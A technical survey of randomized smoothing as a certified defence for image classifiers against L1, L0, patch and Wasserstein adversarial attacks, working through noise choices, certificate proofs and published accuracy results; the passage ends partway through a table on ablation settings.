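# Randomized smoothing against L1, L0 and patch attacks: Laplace, uniform and ablation noise

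## How a vote over altered inputs becomes a guarantee

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many defences for image classifiers, but stronger attacks have later broken most of them. A certified defence is meant to end this cycle by supplying a certificate along with a label. The certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind and size changes the label of that input.

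Randomized smoothing is a certified defence that works with any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's predicted labels. An ordinary model, the base classifier, labels many randomly altered copies of an input, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. The vote share, p, is the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a random copy. If p is high enough, a small change to the input cannot change the winning label. Most later work starts from the Gaussian-noise version analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

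### What the attacker may do

Every certificate is defined for a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

An L2 attack has a bounded Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of squared changes. At size 1.0, the attacker can turn one black pixel white or shift 100 pixels by a tenth of the range each. An L1 attack has a bounded sum of absolute changes. Size 1.0 still allows one black pixel to be turned white, but a change spread evenly over 100 pixels can shift each by only a hundredth of the range. An L0 attack changes a limited number of pixels by any amount, for instance 8 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. A patch attack can change anything inside one square of the image. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) cite a patch of 42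 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, that cut accuracy on the ImageNet photographs to zero. A Wasserstein attack moves brightness across the image, and its size is the amount moved times the distance. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) moved 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, or the equivalent, and reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) to 3%.

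Smoothing protects an image when its random copies are hard to distinguish from those of the attacked image, and the alteration that achieves this depends on the attack. For noise added to pixel values, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that the best contours of equal probability are spheres against L2 attacks and cubes against L1 attacks. Their theorem covers only inputs with p barely above 1/2, but in their experiments cubes also did best against L1 attacks at larger vote shares. Added noise works poorly against L0 attacks because the attacker can change the chosen pixels by as much as their range allows. It works better to replace pixels at random or to ablate them, which means replacing them with a special "no information" value.

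Against patches, the position of the visible pixels matters too. If an 8 by 8 image contains a 3 by 3 patch and each copy shows only four pixels, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a single 2 by 2 block. For Wasserstein attacks, noise on pixel values does not account for how far brightness moves, so *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) adds noise to the flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels instead.

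### The procedure

The steps are nearly the same for every threat model.

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Choose the noise and its strength. For Gaussian noise the strength is the standard deviation, σ.
3. Train the base classifier on altered inputs. A network that has seen only clean images has no reason to label noisy ones correctly. Another option is to put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier; *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses diffusion models, the technique behind image generators, for this.
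4. Draw a small sample of copies and note the leading label. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
5. Draw a fresh, larger sample and compute a lower confidence bound on that label's vote share. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and allowed a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. The sample has to be fresh because a label that won partly by luck would look too strong in the sample that picked it.
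6. If the bound exceeds 1/2, convert it into a certified radius, the largest attack size that the proof covers. Otherwise abstain.
7. Report certified accuracy at each radius: the share of test inputs that the system labels correctly and certifies at that radius or beyond.

Labelling an image without certifying it is much faster. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but 0.15 seconds to label one from 100 copies. The labelling routine abstains when the top two labels are too close to separate, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses exact vote shares, so an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and force the sampled version to abstain.

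### From vote share to guarantee

The overlap argument is the simpler of the two ways to justify step 6. Suppose an attack affects at most a fraction D of the copies. The other copies are unchanged, so the base classifier labels them as before. Even if every affected copy that had the leading label now gets a different one, that label's vote share stays at or above p − D. The label therefore holds whenever p exceeds 1/2 + D. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proves this for ablation, where D is the probability that a copy shows at least one attacked pixel. In the patch example above, p must exceed 0.75 for the block and 0.96 for the scattered pixels.

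With added noise, every copy shifts a little, so D becomes the part of the two distributions of copies that does not overlap. For example, an image might have one pixel whose brightness moves in whole steps, starting at 0. The noise adds between −2 and 2 steps, with the probabilities below, and the attacker raises the brightness by one step.

| Brightness of the copy | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
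| Probability, clean pixel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability, attacked pixel | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ratio, clean to attacked | ∞ | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Worst classifier's rate for the leading label (p = 0.85) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The smaller probability from each column adds up to 0.6 in total, so D is 0.4. The overlap argument gives a guarantee only when p is above 0.9, so it gives none at p = 0.85.

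The likelihood-ratio argument, which rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, gives a stronger guarantee from the same vote. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) presents it in general form. Among all base classifiers with vote share p on the clean input, we look for the one whose vote share falls furthest under the attack. To construct it, we sort the possible copies by the ratio in the table, highest first, and assign the leading label to each in turn until the vote share on the clean input reaches p. Copies with the highest ratio come first because they add the most to the vote before the attack relative to what they add after it.

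At p = 0.85, brightness −2, −1 and 0 use up 0.7, and the remaining 0.15 is half of the probability at brightness 1 and 2. After the attack, this classifier keeps 0.1 + 0.2 from the levels it fills completely and half of 0.6 from the other two, for a total of 0.6. No classifier with the same vote share before the attack can do worse, so the label keeps its majority. Repeating the sum for other values of p puts the threshold at 0.8, against 0.9 from overlap alone. If all five noise steps were equally likely, both arguments would give a threshold of 0.7, because every brightness level that the two distributions share would have ratio 1 and sorting would not help.

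A full certificate requires this to hold for every attack up to the stated size. Because of symmetry, it is usually enough to check one representative attack per size.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio falls steadily in the direction of the attack. The greedy classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, and its vote share after an attack of L2 size r is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This share stays above 1/2 as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. It is tight because, for any larger attack, there is a base classifier with the same vote share p whose smoothed label changes. Certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about the base classifier than p.

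### Noise strength against accuracy

The formula seems to invite more noise, since the radius grows with σ. But p falls as noise destroys the image, and so does clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test inputs that the system labels correctly. Cohen and colleagues measured the exchange on ImageNet, picking the best σ for each radius:

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
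|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Clean accuracy falls by 23 points from the first row to the last. The same pattern appears in recent systems, including *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). Published curves often show, at each radius, the best result from several models trained with different noise. No single deployed model achieves such a curve, so readers should check which σ produced each point.

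Yang and colleagues prove that no choice of noise can remove the conflict. If smoothing keeps images at distance 1 distinguishable and the robustness proof uses only vote shares, the certified radius against L1 or L2 attacks stays below a fixed constant, however many pixels the image has.

### What sampling costs

For a neural network under Gaussian noise, the true p can only be estimated. If all n copies get the same label, the best lower bound on p at failure rate α is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and a 0.1% failure rate, this is about 0.99993, even if the true p is 1. The Gaussian radius therefore stops at about 3.8σ, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ. This ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy against radius drop suddenly to zero. It matters much less for uniform noise, where the radius has a finite limit anyway.

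*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic certificates, objects that even a 0.1% failure rate is unacceptable in security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more copies. The objection to the amount of computation is fair, but when the vote is unanimous, cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to one in a million with the same bound on p takes only exactly twice as many copies. Sampling can never bring the rate to zero. That requires noise with few enough outcomes to count them all, as some L1 and patch methods have.

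Many inputs do not need 100,000 copies. Often the defender only wants to know whether one preset radius holds, and a few hundred votes may settle that. Stopping once the count looks good is invalid, because each look adds another chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses bounds that remain valid throughout sampling. In one version, a hypothetical gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p had a certain value, and that value is ruled out once the gambler's money has grown a thousandfold. In a fair game, the chance of this ever happening is at most 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, this method settled L2 radii of 0.5, 1.25 and 2 with about 530, 2,170 and 2,130 copies on average, and the guarantee still applied to each input individually.

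More copies do not help when the true p is 1/2 or less, because the usual rule assigns all votes outside the leading label to a single rival. It therefore cannot certify a label with 45% of the vote even if the runner-up has 10%. Bounding the runner-up separately solves this. With those shares known exactly, the two-label version of the Gaussian formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.10)), gives a radius of 0.58σ. However, the bounds on all labels must then hold at once, which on ImageNet means dividing the permitted failure rate by 1,000. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce this divisor by using the first sample to lump unlikely labels into one group. They also show that splitting the failure rate in two, for the leader and the runner-up alone, is invalid, and they find errors in how earlier work, including Voráček's, allocates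 the failure rate. Voráček's sample counts rest on the usual rule, so this does not affect them.

### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) proposed a test that takes much less computation but gives up the guarantee for each input. The defender first runs the full smoothing certificate, for one chosen radius, on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only the images that fail it can be false approvals. The defender then sets a threshold on the base classifier's confidence, high enough that noisy copies of those failed images rarely pass, with a correction for what an attack could add. A new input then needs 50 noisy copies for its label and one more for its approval.

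An ordinary smoothing certificate applies to one input. Except with a small probability over the random copies, no attack within the radius changes that input's label. The proxy instead bounds an average over future inputs, each of which an attacker may have altered within the radius. In the main experiments, the expected share of inputs that the proxy approves even though the attack has flipped the label is at most 5%. The average also runs over the choice of calibration images and the noise, so the rate can exceed 5% for an unlucky calibration set. The bound gives no guarantee for any single approved image or any class. Because the 5% is a share of all inputs, and the proxy approved 56% of images on ImageNet at L2 radius 0.14, the bound would allow about 9% of the approved images to be wrong. The measured false-approval rate there was 2.29% of all inputs.

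| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L2 radius 0.14 | Inputs approved | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, with the full certificate for rejected inputs | 72.35% | 829 |

The combined system approves 2.29 points more than the full certificate does, but this surplus equals the false-approval rate, so it adds no proven robustness. At radius 0.5 the proxy alone approved 29% against 55%. The guarantee also assumes that the clean images behind future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and that the attacker cannot see the noise in advance. This may be acceptable for auditing a large dataset or deciding which inputs need the full test, but not for a defender who must vouch for each decision. The savings are relative to a fixed 2,000 copies, and Zargarbashi and colleagues leave combining the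 method with early stopping to future work. Their derivation applies to any noise with a known bound, but their image experiments cover only L2 attacks.

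## Certifying against a bounded total change: L1 and Wasserstein attacks

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 values. An L1 budget of 4 is enough to turn one black pixel white, which uses 3, and change one more value by its full range. Spread evenly, the same budget shifts each value by about a third of a brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. The noise therefore has to hide large changes to a few values.

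### Laplace noise

Laplace noise of scale b has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b) and a standard deviation of √2·b. If an attacker changes one pixel value by t, the probability density of any noisy copy changes by a factor of at most e^(t/b). These factors multiply across pixels, so an attack of total size r changes the probability of any set of noisy copies by a factor of at most e^(r/b), however the attacker spreads the change across pixels.

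Differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record, relies on the same property. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2019) used it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* to derive an early L1 radius. In the worst case their analysis allows, the leading label's share falls from p to p·e^(−r/b) and its rivals' combined share grows from 1 − p to (1 − p)·e^(r/b). The leading label stays ahead if r is below (b/2) ln(p/(1−p)), which is 1.10b at p = 0.9.

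This worst case cannot happen, because the vote shares would not sum to 1. At r = 1.10b the factor is 3, so the leader would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the rivals would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, for a total of only 0.6. Teng, Lee and Yuan (2020), in *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates*, derived the tight radius, −b ln(2(1−p)). It is the smallest attack that could raise the rivals' share to the half they need to win. At p = 0.9 their share must grow fivefold, which takes an attack of 1.61b. A larger radius would fail for some base classifiers. Consider one that gives a rival label to exactly those noisy copies in which one chosen pixel lies more than r above its clean value, where r is the tight radius. The rival has a share of 1 − p before the attack, and raising that pixel by r brings its share to 1/2.

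### Uniform noise

Uniform noise adds an independent value between −L and L to each pixel value. The possible noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2L, and an attack shifts the cube. If the attacker changes one value by r, a fraction r/(2L) of the clean cube falls outside the shifted one. Splitting the same total change over several values leaves slightly less outside, so changing one value is the worst case. Every copy in the overlap is equally likely before and after the attack, so the overlap argument is already tight. The label holds as long as p exceeds 1/2 + r/(2L), which gives Lee and colleagues' radius of L(2p − 1), and this is at most L even when the vote is unanimous.

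Both radii follow from a rule that Yang and colleagues proved for symmetric noise that is independent across pixels and has a log-concave density. Under this rule, the tight L1 radius is the level that the noise on one pixel stays below with probability p. The rule also covers Gaussian noise, and at a standard deviation of 1 the three radii compare as follows.

| Vote share p | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
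|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise gives a larger radius than Laplace noise until the vote share p reaches about 0.94. Near-unanimous votes are common under weak noise, but weak noise cannot certify a large radius. For a target radius of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.5, uniform noise needs a vote share of 0.83 and Laplace noise needs 0.90. If the base classifier performs equally well under both, uniform noise is the better choice for any target radius up to about 1.5 standard deviations.

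The certified accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured agree with this. The table below includes stability training, which penalises a network for responding differently to clean and noisy versions of the same image.

| Certified accuracy at L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
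| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

The fair comparison is between the first two rows for each dataset, because stability training is a separate improvement. Without it, uniform noise still gains 11 points on ImageNet and 15 on CIFAR-10 at radius 4.

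Yang and colleagues also explain geometrically why cubes suit L1 attacks. Suppose the noise is uniform over some flat shape and the attacker shifts it a tiny step to the right. The area of overlap lost is about the length of the step times the height of the shape. Among shapes of area 1, an upright square is 1 unit tall, a disc is 1.13 and a square standing on its corner is 1.41, so the upright square loses the least. The contours of Laplace noise are squares standing on a corner. For a general norm, the best contour is the Wulff crystal, the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy for a given volume. The argument concerns tiny steps, which decide the outcome only when p is close to 1/2, so the theorem is limited to that case.

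No choice of contour helps much against norms above L2, such as L∞, where an attack may change every value in the image by up to a fixed amount. Yang and colleagues prove that certificates based only on vote shares cannot reach useful accuracy beyond an L∞ radius of order 1/√d, where d is the number of values. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the limit is of order 1/388, about two thirds of one brightness level. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches the same rate and concludes that Gaussian noise achieves essentially the best dependence on d. According to *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), the noise on each value must grow with d for norms above L2 but can stay constant for norms below it, including L1.

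### Splitting noise

Uniform noise still requires a large random sample for each image. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) replaced it with splitting noise, which has the same radius formula and can be used without random sampling. For each pixel value, the method draws a split point s uniformly between 0 and 2L. If s is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the copy shows the midpoint of the part that contains the pixel value. With s = 0.6, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.3 and a value of 0.7 becomes 0.8. If s is 1 or more, the copy shows 1/2 regardless of the pixel value, much like the "no information" value in ablation. When L is below 1/2, the method instead splits the range at several evenly spaced points.

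Changing one pixel value alters the copy only if the split point lies between the old value and the new one, which has probability t/(2L) for a change of size t. Adding these probabilities over all pixel values shows that an attack of total size r alters the copy with probability at most r/(2L). By the overlap argument, the label does not change while r is below L(2p − 1).

The summing step works because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), whether or not the events are independent. The split points may therefore depend on each other in any way, as long as each one is uniform on its own. Levine and Feizi use this freedom to reduce the noise to a single random number. They fix an arbitrary offset for each pixel value when they train the classifier. To make a copy, they draw one base split and add it to every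 offset, wrapping around at 2L.

Image files store 256 brightness levels, so only 2L × 255 base splits give different results. At a standard deviation of 3.5, L is about 6.06 and there are roughly 3,090 copies to evaluate. Independent split points would have required 3,090 raised to the power of the number of values in the image. The derandomized version, DSSN, evaluates every copy, so its vote shares are exact and its certificates have no failure rate. Because the runner-up's share is also exact, the radius is L times the gap between the top two shares. A label with 45% of the vote against 10% gets a radius of 0.35L, where the usual rule would abstain.

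The offsets are necessary for accuracy, though not for the proof. If every pixel shared one split point at this noise level, 92% of the copies would be plain grey. With offsets, each copy contains some information about roughly 8% of the values.

The certificate for additive uniform noise can fail if every pixel receives the same noise, as Levine and Feizi show with an image of two pixels. The clean image is (0.8, 0.2), the attacked image is (0.6, 0.4), and L is 0.5. The base classifier returns label A when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. With the same noise added to both pixels, the difference between them is 0.6 in every clean copy and 0.2 in every attacked copy, so the vote for A drops from 100% to zero. The uniform-noise formula would have certified a radius of 0.5, which wrongly covers this attack of size 0.4. With one shared split point, the clean and attacked copies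 differ only if the split falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. This has probability 0.4, which equals the union bound.

On CIFAR-10, splitting noise did better at every radius. The table shows results for the best noise level and training method at each radius, with that model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| L1 radius | Additive uniform noise | DSSN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% (78.8%) | 72.3% (81.5%) |
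| 1.0 | 60.4% (74.3%) | 63.1% (77.9%) |
| 2.0 | 47.1% (63.3%) | 51.3% (68.0%) |
| 3.0 | 38.6% (57.5%) | 42.7% (57.2%) |
| 4.0 | 27.1% (57.5%) | 36.5% (55.0%) |

At the strongest noise tested, certification took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44. To find the source of the extra accuracy, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent split points and ordinary sampling. At moderate noise levels this did no better than additive noise, so the gain there came from exact counting. At high noise levels most of the gain came from the form of the noise. When L is large, additive noise spreads the uninformative values over a wide range that the network must learn to ignore, whereas splitting noise puts them all at 1/2. Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier did not eliminate this difference.

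### Using the valid pixel range

The radii above also cover attacked images with values below 0 or above 1, which a defender can reject. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived certificates that exclude such images. They report significant improvements in certified L1 robustness without retraining the classifier or changing the noise.

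Under independent uniform noise, restricting attacks to valid inputs lowers the vote share p that a certificate needs. With L = 6.06, an unrestricted attack of size 4 on a single value leaves 33% of the clean cube outside the shifted one, so p must be above 0.83. A valid value can change by at most 1, so the worst valid attack changes four values by 1 each. This leaves 29% outside, and a p of 0.79 is enough. This particular saving depends on independent noise. Under DSSN, an attacker who knows the offsets can pick four values whose sensitive split points never coincide, which makes the sum in the union bound exact.

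The same restriction matters when measuring robustness with attacks. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein designed an L1 attack that searches only valid images, and found that earlier work had overestimated the L1 robustness of its defences.

### Two sets of higher figures

Two recent methods report much higher L1 numbers than splitting noise. Neither set of numbers is comparable with the certificates above.

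*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* uses the Laplace bridge, an approximation that converts a Gaussian distribution over a network's raw class scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The method can be combined with uniform or Laplace noise. It runs the network once on the image and replaces the layers before the last with a linear approximation around that image. It then computes how noise would spread the class scores, applies the bridge and draws samples from the Dirichlet distribution. From the share of samples in which the leading class has the highest probability, it computes a lower confidence bound and uses this as p in the radius formula.

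| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled uniform noise, network trained on noise | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Sampled uniform noise, network trained without noise | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Laplace-bridged, uniform noise, network trained without noise | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

The confidence bound accounts for the error in sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes. A theorem in the paper limits the error of the bridge when the scores vary little, but the radius calculation does not use this limit, which also leaves out the error of the linear approximation. The linear approximation's error must be large here, because it is accurate only for small noise, and a uniform-noise radius of 3 needs L above 3, so the noise spans more than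 six times the range of pixel values. In the middle row of the table, networks trained without noise label real noisy copies and certify about 10%, the score of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

Even without these errors, the result would apply only to the linear model built around the clean image. The deployed system receives the attacked image and builds a different linear model around it. So the figures do not prove that the network's label is stable, and are best read as estimates from a surrogate model.

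*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pixel value its own noise strength. Its theorem is sound for a fixed noise pattern. If ordinary noise certifies radius R, multiplying the noise on each value by its own factor certifies a radius of R times the smallest factor, and larger changes to the values with larger factors. With asymmetric Laplace noise, Hong and colleagues report 61% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L1 radius 2 and 46% at radius 4. Asymmetric uniform noise gives 76% at radius 1.5 but certifies nothing from radius 2 on.

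These L1 results come from a version in which a small neural network takes the clean image and sets the noise strengths and a fixed offset to add to each value. The proof keeps these choices unchanged when the attacker alters the image, but in deployment the defender has only the altered image from which to choose the noise. Hong and colleagues argue that the certificate belongs to the clean input, so fixing the noise there keeps it sound. But the same reasoning would certify a classifier with no defence at all. The offset could be a pattern that encodes the answer of an ordinary, vulnerable network, and the base classifier could read the answer from the pattern. Almost every vote would then be unanimous, yet an attacker who fooled the vulnerable network would change the pattern and so the label. The trained offsets were in fact large where the noise was strong. Hong and colleagues also tested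 noise patterns that do not depend on the input, which avoid this problem, but in their L2 experiments these improved the certified radius only slightly or not at all.

### Wasserstein attacks

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi turn the defence against Wasserstein attacks into an L1 problem. They scale each image so that its brightness adds up to 1 and describe a change by the flow across each border between neighbouring pixels. For example, in a row of three pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving 0.1 from the first to the third creates a flow of 0.1 across each of the two borders, for a total of 0.2. This total equals the Wasserstein size of the change, which is the amount moved times the distance. In two dimensions, many flow plans lead from one image to another, and the smallest total equals the Wasserstein distance measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

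An attack of Wasserstein size r is therefore an L1 attack of size r on the flows. The defender adds Laplace noise to every flow, applies the flows to the image and has the base classifier vote as usual. Levine and Feizi divide the L1 radius by √2 because the attack they defend against uses straight-line distance. For colour images, they add noise to each channel separately because that attack does not move brightness between channels.

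The alternative is to add Laplace noise directly to the pixels and convert the L1 certificate. Moving brightness lowers one pixel and raises another, so the conversion divides the certified radius by 2 instead of √2. Noise on flows also damages the image less. Whatever leaves one pixel enters its neighbour, so the total brightness of a square k pixels wide changes only through flows across its edge. The variance of that total grows as 4k, compared with k² for noise on pixels.

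On MNIST, the median certified radius was 0.0132 with noise on flows and 0.0062 with noise on pixels, each at its best noise level. A radius of 0.0132 means moving 1.3% of the image's brightness by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 0.000223. The attack that reduced ordinary classifiers to 3% accuracy had size 0.1, about 450 times as large. These certificates hold at only 95% confidence, based on 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

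Some of the shortfall arises because Levine and Feizi used the differential-privacy radius, although the tight Laplace radius also applies to flows. With the same votes, the tight radius would raise the MNIST median from 0.0132 to about 0.023 and the CIFAR-10 median to about 0.00038. This correction is small compared with the gap between the certified and experimental results. On MNIST, the median attack that the smoothed classifier withstood was about two orders of magnitude larger than the median certified radius. Either a certificate that underestimates the classifier's robustness or an attack that is too weak would produce such a gap, and Levine and Feizi call for work on both. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained on attacked images was more robust to large attacks than the smoothed classifier, but it had no certificate.

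## Certifying against changes to a few pixels: L0 attacks

Added noise works poorly against L0 attacks, so defences remove most of the original pixels from each random copy of the image. A copy then probably contains none of the pixels that the attacker changed.

### Replacing values at random

In Lee and colleagues' scheme, a noisy copy of the image keeps each pixel's value with probability a and changes it to each of the other possible values with probability b. With 256 brightness levels and a = 0.1, b is 0.9/255, or about 0.0035.

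Suppose the attacker changes a single value. After noise is added, all the other values have the same distribution as before the attack, so only the changed one matters.

| What the copy shows at the changed value | Clean value | Attacker's value | One of the 254 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, clean image | 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.896 |
| Probability, attacked image | 0.0035 | 0.1 | 0.896 |
| Ratio, clean to attacked | 28 | 1/28 | 1 |

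The worst base classifier gives the leading label to the copies with ratio 28 first. They contribute a to the label's vote share p before the attack and b after it. The remaining p − a comes from copies with ratio 1, whose contribution doesn't change. The label's share after the attack is therefore p − a + b, so the label keeps its lead if p exceeds 1/2 + a − b, which is 0.596 here. This formula applies when a is at most 1/2. If a is larger, the copies with ratio 1 run out before the vote share reaches this threshold, and the classifier also gives the label to copies in the last group.

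For larger attacks, Lee and colleagues sort all possible copies into regions by the number of values at which a copy differs from the clean image (u) and the number at which it differs from the attacked one (v). Every copy in a region has the same ratio, (a/b)^(v−u), and a formula gives the number of copies in each region. The algorithm assigns regions to the leading label in order of ratio until that label's share after the attack reaches 1/2. The label's share before the attack is then the required p for that attack size. This threshold does not depend on the image, so the defender computes it once for each a and each radius and stores it in a table. To certify an image, the defender looks up the largest radius whose threshold lies below the measured bound on p.

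The probabilities, such as 0.1^150,528, are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the algorithm uses exact whole numbers. Computing a threshold takes less than a second for MNIST and about four days for ImageNet.

On MNIST digits reduced to black and white, with a = 0.8, certified accuracy was 92.1% for changes to one pixel, 77.4% for two and 52.4% for four. Gaussian noise, with its L2 radius converted to L0, gave 88.4%, 70.1% and 25.2%. On ImageNet, where Lee and colleagues count each colour channel as a separate pixel, the best setting for each radius certified 53.8% for changes to one value, 33.8% for three and 17.6% for seven, against 37.2%, 22.6% and 13.8% for Gaussian noise. No single model achieves all of these ImageNet results, because the setting that is best at radius 1, a = 0.4, certifies nothing beyond radius 3.

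Lee and colleagues also tried every possible attack on one or two MNIST pixels, about 307,000 altered versions of each digit. The smoothed classifier withstood all of them on 95.4% of digits at radius 1 and 92.6% at radius 2. The certified accuracy is close to the measured figure at radius 1 but 15 percentage points below it at radius 2. Even a tight certificate can underestimate a classifier's robustness, because it uses only the vote share.

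Knowing more about the base classifier closes such gaps. For a decision tree that uses each binary feature at most once, Lee and colleagues compute the vote share exactly and find the worst attack by dynamic programming. On a molecule dataset, the exact worst-case vote share differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and 0.40 for two.

### Blanking pixels instead

Levine and Feizi keep k of the d pixels, chosen uniformly at random, and blank the rest. By the overlap argument, the certificate needs only D, the probability that a copy shows at least one attacked pixel. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the k visible pixels, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from d. If the attacker has changed r pixels, C(d−r, k) of these choices avoid all of them. Therefore

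D = 1 − C(d−r, k)/C(d, k)

and the leading label holds if p exceeds 1/2 + D.

With k = 45 of MNIST's 784 pixels visible, a single changed pixel appears in 5.7% of copies. The probability D that a copy shows at least one changed pixel rises to 0.378 for eight changed pixels, so certifying against eight requires a vote share above about 0.88. D is 0.480 for 11 changed pixels and 0.511 for 12, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify against more than 11.

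Levine and Feizi's median certified radius on MNIST was 8 pixels, against 4 for Lee and colleagues' random replacement. Lee and colleagues used black-and-white digits and Levine and Feizi used greyscale ones, but this does not distort the comparison much, because changing r grey pixels changes at most r pixels after conversion to black and white. Levine and Feizi also repeated their test with the larger samples and stricter failure rate that Lee and colleagues used, and the medians stayed the same.

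On ImageNet, the median certified radius was 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation and 1 for Lee and colleagues' random replacement, but the units differ. Levine and Feizi count whole pixels, in which all three colour channels may change, whereas Lee and colleagues count single channel values. Ablation certifies more in either unit. In channel values the comparison is still 16 to 1, not 48 to 1, because an attacker can spread 16 changed values over 16 pixels. In whole pixels, random replacement certifies none at the median.

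Ablation does better than random replacement because its base classifier can see which pixels are genuine. Its certification rule is slightly stricter. If ablation keeps a fraction a of the pixels, it needs a vote share above 1/2 + a to certify one changed pixel, while random replacement needs one above 1/2 + a − b, which is 0.0035 lower in the example above. Levine and Feizi calculate that, at the same threshold of 0.596, an ablated ImageNet copy shows 14,521 values and carries 116,168 bits of information about the original. A randomly replaced copy keeps slightly more values but carries only 50,590 bits, because the genuine values are mixed with false ones. The calculation treats all images as equally likely, which is not true of real photographs, but the measured accuracies also favour ablation. Lee and colleagues' classifier labelled 35% of clean ImageNet images correctly with 10% of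 values kept, while Levine and Feizi's labelled 61% correctly with only 2% of pixels visible.

### Choosing k and encoding the blank

The number of visible pixels has opposite effects on the vote and on the threshold. The last column below is calculated from the formula for D, and the other figures are Levine and Feizi's measurements on MNIST.

| Visible pixels k | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest radius a unanimous vote could certify |
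|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 15 | 86.1% | 0 | 35 |
| 25 | 93.1% | 5 | 21 |
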